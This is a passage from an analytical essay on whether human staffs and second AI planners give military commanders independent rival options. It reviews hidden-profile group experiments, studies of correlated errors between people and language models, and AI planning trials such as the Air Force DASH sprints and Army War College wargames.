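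In the experiment, groups of four students chose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of 18 groups chose the strongest candidate. When most of that candidate's good points were divided among the members, only 18% of 38 groups did, even though the experimenters had warned everyone that members might have different information. In the groups whose information favoured one particular rival, discussion raised individual support for that rival from 61% to 75%. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes a version with financial incentives in which groups still usually chose the inferior option.

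*Information Sharing and Team Performance*, a meta-analysis by Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, covers 72 studies and 4,795 groups. Groups spent much more time discussing shared facts than unshared ones (a correlation of 0.69, where zero would mean equal time). Groups that brought out more unshared information performed better (0.50), and the link between performance and general openness in discussion was weaker (0.32). Groups also shared more information when their discussion followed a set structure (0.41).

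Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch conclude that groups share less information when their members' knowledge overlaps less. A headquarters that gives its rival team separate sources, as the theory of joint failure recommends, may therefore create the kind of group that tends not to share what it knows.

Discussing unshared facts is necessary for a good group decision but may not be enough. *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) found that the quality of a group's decision depended only on how much unshared information it discussed. But in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt had people form a view from partial information and then read the record of a discussion in which every fact came up. The readers hardly ever found the best candidate if their own information had misled them, apparently because they judged the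 new facts in light of the choice they had already made.

That finding complicates the case for blind drafting. An officer who has spent three hours planning a southern crossing may discount a patrol report from the south because her plan depends on its being wrong. Her own draft can anchor her much as the AI's would have. A staff could reduce this risk by collecting everyone's facts before anyone names a preferred option.

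### When the members already disagree

Stasser and Titus hoped that conflict would bring out unshared facts. In some of their groups, half of the members received information favouring one weaker candidate and half received information favouring another. Only 12% of these groups chose the best candidate, compared with 24% of the groups whose members all received information favouring the same candidate. There were so few groups that the difference could easily be due to chance.

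Schulz-Hardt and colleagues repeated the test with a better design. Students first studied partial information about four applicants for a pilot's job and stated their preferences. The experimenters then formed groups of three based on those preferences.

| Group before discussion | Chose the best applicant |
|---|---|
| All prefer the same wrong applicant | 7% (2 of 28) |
| Members disagree, and all are wrong | 26% (12 of 46) |
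| Members disagree, and one is right | 62% (26 of 42) |
| All have complete information | 100% (19 of 19) |

Disagreement seems to have helped even when nobody was right. The groups that disagreed mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 54% in the groups that agreed, and talked for 26 minutes instead of 15. In one of the unanimous groups, the members compared preferences, found that they matched, and stopped without mentioning any facts.

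The increase from 7% to 26% is only just statistically significant. The increase to 62% may partly reflect who the dissenters were, because the experimenters could not randomly assign who preferred the best applicant, and someone who picks the right person on partial information might also be a better judge. Still, the results suggest that a rival option can be useful even if it is wrong, provided that somebody believes in it enough to argue. Assigned opposition may have a similar but weaker effect. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, devil's advocacy led to better decisions than free discussion on a task of this type, but also to more personal friction.

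### AI systems that run the discussion

Researchers have recently tried language models as facilitators, whose job is to draw facts out of people without proposing an answer. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) had 281 groups of five choose a city for a sporting event. Some groups had no help, some saw one reminder to share what they knew, and some had a human facilitator. The rest had GPT-4o, which posted a message every 90 seconds, prompted people to contribute and kept a tally of pros and cons. Groups with the AI shared more information, but neither the AI nor the human facilitators significantly improved group decisions.

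Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, got a better result in an experiment where 138 groups of three each chose a job candidate. Their system used GPT-5 to decide when a message would help. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members, or argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. The share of groups in which all three members chose the right candidate rose from 33% to 57%.

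The way information was distributed among members may explain why the experiments' results differed, and this would fit the earlier findings well. In the city task, every member's information favoured the same wrong city, whereas in the hiring task each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so the AI had a disagreement to work with. But this is only a reasonable guess, because the models, group sizes and timing of messages also differed.

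The hiring result may also depend less on bringing out hidden facts than it appears to. A group succeeded only if its vote was unanimous, and groups with AI help were much more likely to reach a unanimous vote of any kind. Groups whose members each had a private AI assistant brought out barely more of the six private facts about the right candidate than unaided groups did (1.9 against 1.7). Yet their success rate rose as much as that of groups with a shared facilitator, which themselves brought out only 2.3.

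When a staff reads the same false map as its AI planner, the situation is closer to the city task, because everyone's evidence favours the south. A facilitator would probably bring more facts into the discussion without changing where the division crosses.

The experimenters made the problem artificially difficult for all these groups by arranging the facts so that the private ones were decisive. The failure rates therefore do not show how often real staffs miss an answer they collectively hold. The participants were also mostly students or online recruits who talked for a few minutes or half an hour, and the pilot-selection groups had to rely on memory. A headquarters has documents, more time, and specialists who know each other's responsibilities, all of which should help. It also has ranks, which could make it harder for a captain to say that the commander's preferred plan relies on a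 bad map.

### Reversing the assumptions

Suppose the AI planner's southern crossing depends on three assumptions: the southern bank is weak, the division has to cross, and the engineers can build a bridge in six hours. A staff that accepts all three and plans a night crossing nearby has tested the timing and the choice of units, but not the framing. To test the framing, it has to reverse an assumption. If it assumes the southern bank is strong, it has to look north. If it assumes the division doesn't have to cross, it may think of closing the roads with artillery.

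A counter-plan of this kind can be worse than an ordinary rival option in most missions and still protect the commander better. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the staff in the earlier shared-feed example now plans as though the sensors were deceived, and that its plan fails in 15% of ordinary missions and 20% of deceived ones. The staff's overall failure rate rises from 10.5% to 15.5%, but both plans fail in only 19 missions per thousand, down from 38. Judges who score plans one at a time, as they did in 1986, would rate this staff lower. None of the experiments measured whether a plan built on reversed assumptions fails in different situations from the original, which is what a headquarters most needs to know.

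The calculation also shows why sincerity may matter less for a written plan than for a debate. If the southern bank turned out to be strong, a plan to cross in the north would still work, even if the officer who wrote it thought the exercise was pointless. Her lack of conviction is more likely to do harm later, when she has to persuade the commander to take the plan seriously.

Critics can reverse only what somebody has identified as an assumption. The claim that the southern bank was weak came from the map, so the staff would probably have listed it as a fact, and a team that reversed every listed assumption would leave it alone. Any "fact" that rests on a single source therefore belongs among the candidates for reversal. The staff can't try every combination of reversals, since ten beliefs give more than a thousand, so it makes sense to begin with the beliefs that would ruin the machine's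 plan if they were wrong.

Reversing a belief doesn't show whether it is true. The commander now has a plan for a weak southern bank and a plan for a strong one, and to choose between them she needs evidence that did not come from the map. A supply officer may already have some, such as a driver's remark about fresh tracks near the ford. If the meeting begins with the two plans, he will probably say which one he prefers and not mention the remark. He is more likely to mention it if the commander begins by asking each officer what they know about the southern bank that is not on the map.

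## Measured overlap between human and AI errors

A commander who asks her officers what they know that is not on the map is counting on them to notice things an AI planner would miss. Researchers have recently begun to measure how far people and models differ by giving both the same problems and comparing their mistakes. The tasks range from spotting fake photographs to buying a missile. A model's errors usually overlap less with people's errors than with another model's, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the task.

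### Photographs that may be fake

A fake photograph resembles the hidden force on the southern bank because in both cases someone has made false evidence look sound. For *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in civil disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. Six image generators each imitated every photograph, producing 1,200 fakes. 136 adults without forensic training judged 20 images each, and four models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL) judged all 1,400.

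People were right 64.8% of the time and mistook real photographs for fakes about as often as they mistook fakes for real ones. The models never called a real photograph fake, but on average they caught only 44% of the fakes. The correlation in which images were judged correctly was between 0.66 and 0.84 for any two models, but only between 0.26 and 0.34 for people and a model. All four models missed the same 38.8% of fakes, whereas four independent judges of the same average skill would all have missed 9.9%.

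A commander mainly needs to know how often her staff will be right when the machine is wrong. On 18.8% of the images, most people were right and most models were wrong, and on 15.2% most of both groups were wrong. When most models were wrong, most people were therefore right about 55% of the time. Most models were right and most people wrong on 10.4% of the images, which is about 41% of the images that most people got wrong.

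Participants' reasons help explain the difference. One fake showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced raw tomatoes. All four models confidently called it real, and GPT-5.1 mentioned the natural textures and lighting. One participant rejected it because nobody would serve burnt food with good tomatoes. Participants appealed to intuition or everyday experience in roughly one in five of their reasons, while the models almost never did. Two judges who share an input can therefore still differ if one of them knows something about the world that makes the input look odd. An officer watching drone video of the southern bank might wonder why no cattle are grazing there, but she could not do that with a fused map that shows only unit symbols.

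People's accuracy rose with their confidence, from about 30% near the bottom of the scale to 82% at the top. The models tended to be less accurate when they were more confident, and three of the four never answered "unsure".

The correlations probably exaggerate how much people add. The human record for an image rested on two or three judgements on average, often by different people, while each model's record came from one consistent source. Careless slips by individuals are independent of the machine's errors, so they lower the correlation without being useful. The models were also all strongly biased towards calling images real, which accounts for some of their agreement. Participants knew that some images were fake, whereas a staff may have no reason to suspect its feed.

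### The same comparison on other tasks

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a test on AI safety topics such as deception and bias. Committees of people were right on 62.5% of the items and a model on 65.3%. Errors correlated at 0.41 between people and a model, and at 0.60 between two models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini. If the right answer were always chosen when either source had it, a person and a model would score 78% to 79%, and the two models would score 74.9%. People would therefore add about 13 points to one model's score, and a second model would add 9 or 10.

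People and models came much closer to independence in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), which compares two specially trained models, working as a pair, with the majority view of 48 experts on 89 pitches for management research. The models and the experts were both wrong on 20 pitches, only the models on 13, and only the experts on 32. If their errors had been independent, they would both have been wrong on about 19, so the coincident-failure ratio is 1.04. But the experts made too many errors to be a good safeguard. They were wrong on 58% of the pitches and right on only 13 of the 33 that the models got wrong.

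The table shows how often two planners would fail together at each of these correlations if each fails in 10.5% of missions, as in the river example. Independent planners would fail together in 11 missions per thousand.

| Task | Correlation, people and a model | Joint failures per 1,000 | Correlation, two models | Joint failures per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake photographs | 0.26–0.34 | 35–43 | 0.66–0.84 | 73–90 |
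| AI safety questions | 0.41 | 50 | 0.60 | 67 |
| Judging research pitches | 0.03 | 14 | – | – |

The invented river figures gave 38 joint failures, which happens to lie within the range for photographs. Nobody knows whether military plans would produce similar correlations. A different mix of easy and hard missions would change the correlations, even with the same planners.

Some of the difference between people and models comes from the kinds of question each finds hard. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) describes a test made of questions that are easy for most people. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solved. Models did badly at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. Across 19 kinds of question, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was -0.64, where -1 would mean exactly opposite orders. Even so, people were right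 on about 84% of the visual questions and models on 83%, so people were hardly better than the models where the models were weakest. (The two figures come from somewhat different sets of questions.)

People's and models' mistakes look much more alike when they reason in words about everyday situations. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people and models often made similar errors on the same items, including some items that differed by a single word. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) reports that models make broadly the same categories of error as people, although the order of information affects models less. If this pattern is general, a staff will add most by examining raw imagery or the ground itself, and less by reasoning from the same written reports as the AI planner.

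### Forecasts and their shared outcomes

Forecasting is closer to planning than these tests are, because nobody can know the answer when making a forecast. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) used 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known, taken from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for every question, based only on its title and background text. A forecast's error is the probability minus the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. For example, a 70% forecast for an event that does not happen has an error of 0.7.

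The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By the formula for dependent sources, three such models are equivalent to only about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as probably having answers in the models' training data. Without those questions, the correlation was 0.78.

Much of the 0.77 correlation between the models' errors could be arithmetic, because the errors are measured against the same outcomes. Suppose two forecasters independently pick random probabilities, with a standard deviation of 20 points, for questions of which 40% turn out yes. Their errors will still have a correlation of 0.86, because both forecasts tend to be too low when the answer is yes and too high when it is no. The 0.77 is therefore weak evidence that the models share beliefs. Spiro contrasts it with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from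 other researchers' earlier work. The study doesn't give the correlation between the models' errors and the human crowd's on the same questions, which would be the most useful number for a headquarters. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by between 7 and 14 points on average, which is better evidence of a common bias.

Spiro also looked for signs that models had begun to influence people. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and 179 questions were open both before and after. Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before November 2022 with its first after February 1, 2023. The crowd had moved slightly towards the models' answers, but it had also moved towards the truth, and after adjusting for that, Spiro found no detectable influence from the models. The best estimate was a shift of 0.2 points towards the models for every 10 points of difference between them and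 the crowd, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.3 to 0.7.

A test of this size had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Forecasters had also been able to use ChatGPT for little more than two months, while the proxy for the models' influence was a set of forecasts from models that Spiro ran in 2025. The result is therefore poor evidence about officers who use a chatbot every day.

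Spiro's findings about the period before ChatGPT may matter more for rival options. Spiro sorted questions into five categories and calculated the average error in each. On technology questions, the models overestimated the chance of a yes by 25 points, and so did the human crowd. Across the five categories, the models' average errors had a correlation of 0.87 with the crowd's. The crowd is unlikely to have copied the models, because the public could not yet use them, so Spiro concludes that the models learned human biases from human writing. If so, staff who have never used an AI planner could still share its biases.

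Five categories are weak evidence for this idea, though it is plausible. The correlation just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it drops to 0.55 without technology, which had only 16 questions from before ChatGPT. The shared outcomes are also a problem here, because a chance run of events that failed to happen would make both the crowd and the models look too optimistic about technology. The correlation fell to -0.28 after ChatGPT's release, but that figure is based on 60 questions, and chance could easily explain the change.

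Forecasting models have also improved greatly. In Spiro's data, the crowd's average squared error was 0.084, about half that of the best model (0.161), though the crowd could follow the news and the models could not. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) reports a similar tie between models and skilled forecasters on another benchmark, ForecastBench.

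Equal scores weaken one argument for a human rival option, that people are better than AI, but they don't show whether people and bots get the same questions wrong. If AI planners improve as forecasting bots have, a human staff will be useful mainly because it fails on different occasions than the AI does.

### One missile programme, planned 240 times

The comparison closest to staff work is in *Artificial Intelligence for Unbiased Acquisition Planning* (Last, 2026), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis that uses the Joint Common Missile programme to compare how people and models plan. In 2004 the US Army and Navy approved a plan to develop the missile for four types of aircraft in a single step, and they cancelled the programme six months later. Its successor started with fewer features and only two of the aircraft, and it reached the troops.

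In the case file, the programme office expected development to take 48 months and each missile to cost $108,000 to $120,000, while independent analysts expected 72 to 144 months and $153,000 per missile. Planners had to choose between developing everything in one step and spreading the work over two or three. Thirty-one acquisition professionals had already answered these questions without AI in a survey published in 2020. Last gave the same file and questions to eight models, 30 times each.

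To compare how varied the answers were, Last used Shannon entropy. If pᵢ is the share of answers that chose option i, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is zero when every answer is the same and highest when the answers are spread evenly. With three options, the maximum is log₂ 3, or about 1.585.

| Planners | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 professionals | 22.6% | 41.9% | 35.5% | 1.54 |
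| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (30 runs) | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.88 |
| Seven other models (210 runs) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| All models (240 runs) | 96.3% | 3.8% | 0% | 0.23 |

Entropy measures variety, not quality, so professionals choosing at random would have scored about as high. The comparison is also between 31 different people and repeated runs of eight models, and one officer who answered 30 times would presumably repeat herself too. But the models also agreed with one another, since all eight most often chose the same step.

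A professional picked at random from this group would have had a 77% chance of proposing a staged programme, which seven of the models never proposed. For a commander with a plan from one of those seven models, a staged programme would have been a real alternative.

Last also checked for signs of several biases, using fixed rules about which options a planner selected. One was the planning fallacy, which means judging a project by its own plan and ignoring how similar projects turned out.

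| Sign of bias | Professionals | AI runs |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism | 45% | 96% |
| Anchoring on the programme office's figures | 42% | 91% |
| Planning fallacy | 39% | 88% |
| Difficulty making trade-offs | 55% | 96% |
| Confirmation bias | 32% | 88% |

These five findings overlap, because a planner who chose the short schedule and the low cost triggered several of the rules at once. Some of the numbers also conflict. By the thesis's own definition, optimism requires the 48-month schedule, which only 91% of the AI runs chose. The share of professionals who chose that schedule is 42% in one place and 57% in another. Even so, people clearly made the same kinds of mistake as the models, but roughly half as often.

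Last's explanation is that the models followed most of the documents in the file, which supported the programme office, over the independent estimate, which alone disagreed. This is a guess, and the experiment did not vary the file to test it. If it is right, an AI planner could be misled when nearly all of a headquarters' reports repeat one original source.

The people may look better than they are because they had discussed the benefits of developing weapons in stages before the survey, and most of them then recommended doing so. None of them proposed the combination of parts and aircraft that later succeeded. This is also a single case, and the failure of a one-step plan in 2004 doesn't prove that a staged one would have worked then.

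Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only model that ever proposed stages, and it used the independent cost estimate in 63% of its runs, compared with about 45% of the professionals. On Last's 15-point scale for planning quality, it averaged 11.5, ahead of the professionals (10.3) and the other seven models (7.3). One person did all the scoring, and the professionals' average is an estimate from group totals, so Sonnet's lead over them may mean little. Claude Opus 4.6 chose one step and the programme office's figures every time, so a buyer could not have predicted the difference between the two models from their shared maker.

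### Crises in which no answer is right

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) used four crisis games that have no correct answer, unlike the missile case, where researchers could look back at what happened. Groups of students in the United States played a government or organisation in each game, choosing economic, security and political actions from a menu. Six models later received the same briefings and menus.

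The models made the same choice as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% of the time in the second. The researchers suggest that models update their strategies differently as a crisis becomes more complex. A simpler explanation is that the models had less information. The students heard and discussed the results of the first round before choosing again, while the published prompt asked the models for both rounds in a single reply.

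The study also measured agreement within the whole group on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.41 among the models and 0.39 with the students included. By this measure, the students differed from the models hardly more than the models differed from one another. Adding people does not automatically add variety, at least when they have the same briefing and the same short list of options.

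None of these studies gave people and models the same live military feed and then compared their plans with the enemy's true position. Apart from the fake photographs, nobody had tampered with the material to deceive both people and models. A false feed would probably increase the overlap in errors, and so would ordinary contact with the AI planner. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) argue that doctors and models plausibly fail on different cases, but that this independence erodes when doctors defer to the model. They want each hospital to measure the overlap on its own cases before it adopts a system.

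### A second AI as the rival

A headquarters short of officers might ask a second AI planner to write the rival option. The second planner would need only seconds or minutes, and it could not anchor on the first plan unless someone showed it. In the AI safety test, a second model contributed roughly three quarters as much as people did. The missile case also shows that one model can differ from the rest.

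The main objection is that models' mistakes resemble each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, tested mostly on questions with ten possible answers, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design gave the same wrong answer more often. So did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed, which suggests that models may make more similar errors as they improve.

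This measure shows how closely two models' mistakes match when both fail, but not how often both fail. People might also fall for the same wrong answers, since some are more tempting than others, but Kim and colleagues had no human answers to compare. Matching mistakes are still more dangerous for a commander than differing ones, because the two plans then appear to confirm each other.

Using the second AI as a reviewer has a related weakness. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked any mistake it shared with them as correct. An AI reviewer that trusted the false map would likewise approve a crossing based on it.

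Adding more models does not solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Wilson found the same among forecasting bots, where a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points and the ten best almost matched them. A commander who reads her options instead of counting votes might do better than a majority, but she would have to recognise the right answer among many confident wrong ones.

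Buying the second planner from a different company seems an obvious remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed:

- In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a checker from a different model family shared no fewer errors with the model it was checking against.
- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that a change of family is not a consistent source of different errors. Training the same model again from a different random starting point added the equivalent of only 0.11 of an independent judge.
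- *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares models from 20 providers and finds little diversity to exploit.

According to Ghanem, likely reasons are that companies train on much of the same public text, build on common base models and test against the same benchmarks. A headquarters would do better to choose the second planner by its record of errors. In the fact-checking study, replacing the original judge's verdicts with those from a second stage improved accuracy by 10 points where the two made the least similar errors and by 3 points where their errors were most similar. There were only six such arrangements, so the evidence is weak.

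Accuracy can also make up for a lack of independence. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which employers used models to rank applicants. The employers hired the best people when each used one of the newest models, even though those models were more alike than a random selection. The same can happen with rival options, as some invented but not unreasonable figures show. Suppose the AI planner fails in 5% of missions. If a second AI also fails in 5%, and the correlation between their failures is 0.75, both will fail in 38 of every thousand missions. If a human staff fails in 20%, with a correlation of 0.3, the staff and the planner will both fail in 36. The staff therefore protects the commander about as well as the second AI, despite failing four times as often. If the staff failed much more often than that, the second AI would be the better rival.

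A headquarters can have both its staff and a second AI draft options, and adding the second AI costs little. Ghanem points out that a group of models, however large, still judges work against a specification it did not write and cannot question. To avoid inheriting the first AI's framing, the second should therefore start from the original order, like a staff that drafts without seeing the first AI's plan.

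## Military planning trials with AI

American headquarters and staff colleges have been testing AI planners in exercises since 2024. Their reports mostly cover the software's speed and how good its plans look. They also show what material the people and the software shared, such as a briefing pack or a scenario text. This shared material matters more when judging whether a rival option is independent.

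### Fast options in the Air Force sprints

The US Air Force ran three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) in Las Vegas in 2025. Software teams had about two weeks to build tools for one part of air battle management, and military operators then tried them.

In DASH-1, US and Canadian staff worked through one combat scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. They found three times as many valid solutions with AI, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. An Air Force colonel described the AI's errors as "on par with human error". The AI run always came second, so practice may explain part of the gain.

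In the DASH-2 trial, human staff and AI tools planned how to match weapons to targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Some of the AI plans would not have worked. A general on the project said the mistakes were subtle, such as overlooking which sensor suits the weather. A reviewing officer is more likely to miss such mistakes than absurd ones.

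The Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), reports that the software was as accurate as people. It also says that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 solutions per problem, but they may not contain many different ideas. One tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and a single change to its algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. One fault therefore caused more than two thirds of that tool's invalid recommendations. If the fault concerned weather, all 300 solutions to a bad-weather problem could fail for the same reason.

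DASH-3 required complete courses of action that combined air operations with space, cyber and electronic warfare. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the AI tools took less than a minute, and that 97% of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid. American, Canadian and British operators took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met that standard. Richards and Arrington describe a viable plan as one that could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces.

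The comparison was uneven. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* reports that people and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company with the 97% tool had reworked every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance for its software. The operators had an hour, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. Most had trained only for air operations, and one junior airman had no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also had to use unclassified stand-ins for the performance data they knew.

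The 97% figure is also for the best of several tools, whereas the 48% covers the operators as a group. Henley gives no scores for the other tools, and quotes an operator who called some of the machine's outputs "about 80% solutions". Bad weather, which had caused errors in DASH-2, was only partly included. Human controllers manually announced its effects, such as an airfield closure.

### Is a weak rival option worth having?

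The DASH-3 scores suggest that a staff's option could be independent of the machine's and still be too poor to use. If each side's plans fail as often as its options were unviable, and the failures are independent, the machine's plan fails in 30 of every thousand missions and both plans fail in about 16. The staff's option could therefore save at most 14 of those 30 missions.

To get that benefit, the commander has to recognise the right plan. Only one of the two plans works in about 519 missions, and in 504 of those it is the machine's. If she picks the workable plan four times out of five, she fails in about 12% of missions, compared with 3% if she always follows the machine. She would have to pick correctly more than 97% of the time for the rival option to help her. She could do better by following the machine unless she had a strong reason not to, but that reason would have to come from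 the staff.

However, viability scores do not test a premise that both sides accept. The briefing for DASH-3 included the probability that each missile or jammer would defeat its target. If it had overstated a jammer's chances, a plan that relied on the jammer would still have counted as viable. Suppose one briefing in ten contains a false premise that ruins every plan built on it. The scores stay at 97% for the machine and 48% for the staff, but the machine's plans fail in 12.7% of missions, and both sides' plans fail in 11.4%. The premise causes almost nine in ten of these joint failures. A rough staff plan that avoided the premise could be more useful to the commander than a polished one that accepted it.

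This doesn't strengthen the case for the DASH-3 staff's options, because the staff read the same pages as the software. Their options were presumably as exposed to a false premise as the machine's, and less well made. The reply supports giving a staff its own information. Without that, a second plan of lower quality adds little.

Poor viability is easier to fix than a shared premise, because software is good at checking fuel, range and timing. At the Army's Command and General Staff College in November 2025, 32 officers wrote courses of action and an AI agent worked out the result of each move in a wargame. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (2026) reports that the agent detected a fuel shortage at a staging base that the supply planners had missed. The officers corrected the agent when it underestimated how many missiles the enemy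 could fire at once.

A staff could draft its rival option without AI and then have a program check the arithmetic. The program should only list the faults, and the staff should fix them, because ideas tend to converge when a model rewrites them.

Using software from several companies does not provide separate framings either. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'* explains that all the DASH-3 teams worked from the Air Force's own model of command decisions, which maps more than 50 decision points. The Air Force also briefed them on the requirements and the outputs it expected. The teams were free to design how their software got from one to the other, much like the students who wrote launch programs from one specification.

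In May 2026 the Air Force went further and linked tools from different companies in a chain. One identified what was on the battlefield, another matched weapons to it and another generated courses of action, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). The early findings again concern speed and the number of options. A diversity of planners protects a commander when each works on the whole problem in parallel, but in a chain each tool builds on the output of the one before it. If the first tool mistakes a decoy for a headquarters, the others will plan a strike on the decoy.

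### A flawed plan and a missing issue

The Army War College example of anchoring comes from *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026). On July 18, 2025, a team of theatre-level staff officers played a wargame about the Pacific with access to Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The instructors were wary after earlier experiments, so they initially discouraged the team from using it. Once they allowed it, the team immediately asked Donovan for solutions.

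Donovan's plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players realised this about half an hour into the game, and even then one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that relying on the machine delayed the team's corrections and nearly made it lose the game.

This fits the laboratory evidence on anchoring, though no comparison team planned without Donovan. It also suggests that a waiting period can't replace blind drafting. Wilcox and Metcalf mention no written plan from before the team could use Donovan, and without one the players had nothing of their own to compare with Donovan's answer. The players eventually caught the error because a shortage of resources shows up as soon as someone tries to carry out the plan, but a false premise about the enemy might have stayed hidden for the whole game.

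Student strategists and the AI may have shared a blind spot in another exercise, on July 1. The students had to propose a US policy in response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their proposal was far less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation, but neither the students nor the AI mentioned Taiwan. The lead facilitator remarked that student proposals had been omitting Taiwan since it dropped out of the news.

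The two proposals were easy to tell apart, yet neither mentioned Taiwan. The most obvious common cause is the scenario text, which did not mention it either. Wilcox and Metcalf offer a different explanation, that models can't reason about situations without precedent. This is hard to accept for Taiwan, because models train on a great deal of writing about it. The model more likely answered the question as the scenario posed it, as the students did. Asking directly which regional issues the proposal left out might have settled the matter.

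The case is suggestive at best, and Wilcox and Metcalf call their own evidence anecdotal. The students had the machine's recommendation during the exercise, so it may have narrowed their thinking, although the facilitator's remark implies that the omission was already common. Still, the facilitator who found the gap had written neither proposal and could compare both with other classes' work.

### When AI agents write the problem statement

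Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment at the Command and General Staff College in which AI agents wrote the problem statement themselves. Fourteen students analyzed the mission in about five hours with minimal AI support, while two others built agents that produced a parallel analysis in two hours. Both teams used the same order, annexes, commander's guidance and manuals.

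One agent listed tasks, facts, assumptions and limits, and another analysed the enemy and the terrain. A third combined their results into a problem statement, a mission statement and criteria for judging courses of action. The last agent turned all this into a briefing without access to the original order, so it could not notice anything the others had left out. To avoid bias, the experimenters had a different company's model write the agents' instructions. This could not make the agents independent of the human staff, because both worked from the same order and manuals.

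An agent that proposes the criteria for comparing plans influences the choice between them as well as the search for them. In the river example, suppose the machine's criteria are crossing time, demand for bridging equipment and casualties on the far bank. A staff that drafts blind may propose closing the roads with artillery, but that plan has no crossing time to compare, and none of the criteria covers whether the enemy escapes. The staff should therefore draft its own criteria blind, along with its plans.

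The experimenters scored the agents' briefing by how closely it matched the human staff's, with 100% for an exact match. It scored 60%, or 90% without the slides that depended on maps and diagrams, which the agents could not draw. On this scale, agents score higher for repeating the staff's mistakes than for correcting them.

Suppose a mission analysis consists of 20 judgements and the staff gets 16 right. Planner A matches the staff on all 20. Planner B gets two of the staff's 16 correct judgements wrong but avoids all four of the staff's mistakes.

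| | Equivalence to the staff | Correct judgements | Judgements that planner and staff both get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner A | 100% | 16 | 4 |
| Planner B | 70% | 18 | 0 |

Planner B is more accurate and much more useful working alongside this staff, but it scores 30 points lower. The article includes a real example of this problem, describing the agents' problem statements as clearer and more concise than the staff's. A strict equivalence scale would count that improvement as a departure from the staff's statements.

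Taken literally, 90% equivalence means that a human staff and a set of agents, working separately from the same documents, produced nearly the same text, which is a warning sign if one is meant to serve as a rival to the other. But the number is too crude to measure overlap. The experimenters were also comparing the products' quality, so their ratings may mix quality with content, and agreement on correct points does no harm. The article acknowledges that an AI's coherent prose can hide conflicting priorities that a human staff would have brought out by arguing.

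Scoring against separate requirements avoids the problem of judging equivalence. In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) had experts write ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and 1,257 requirements for a sound mission analysis. A brief meets a requirement if it makes the necessary judgement, whatever the wording. The best of twenty models met 62% of the requirements. Every model did worse as the requirements became less explicit. Models met 58% of those stated outright in a single document, 49% of those that combined several facts, and 33% of the unwritten requirements that the planner had to infer.

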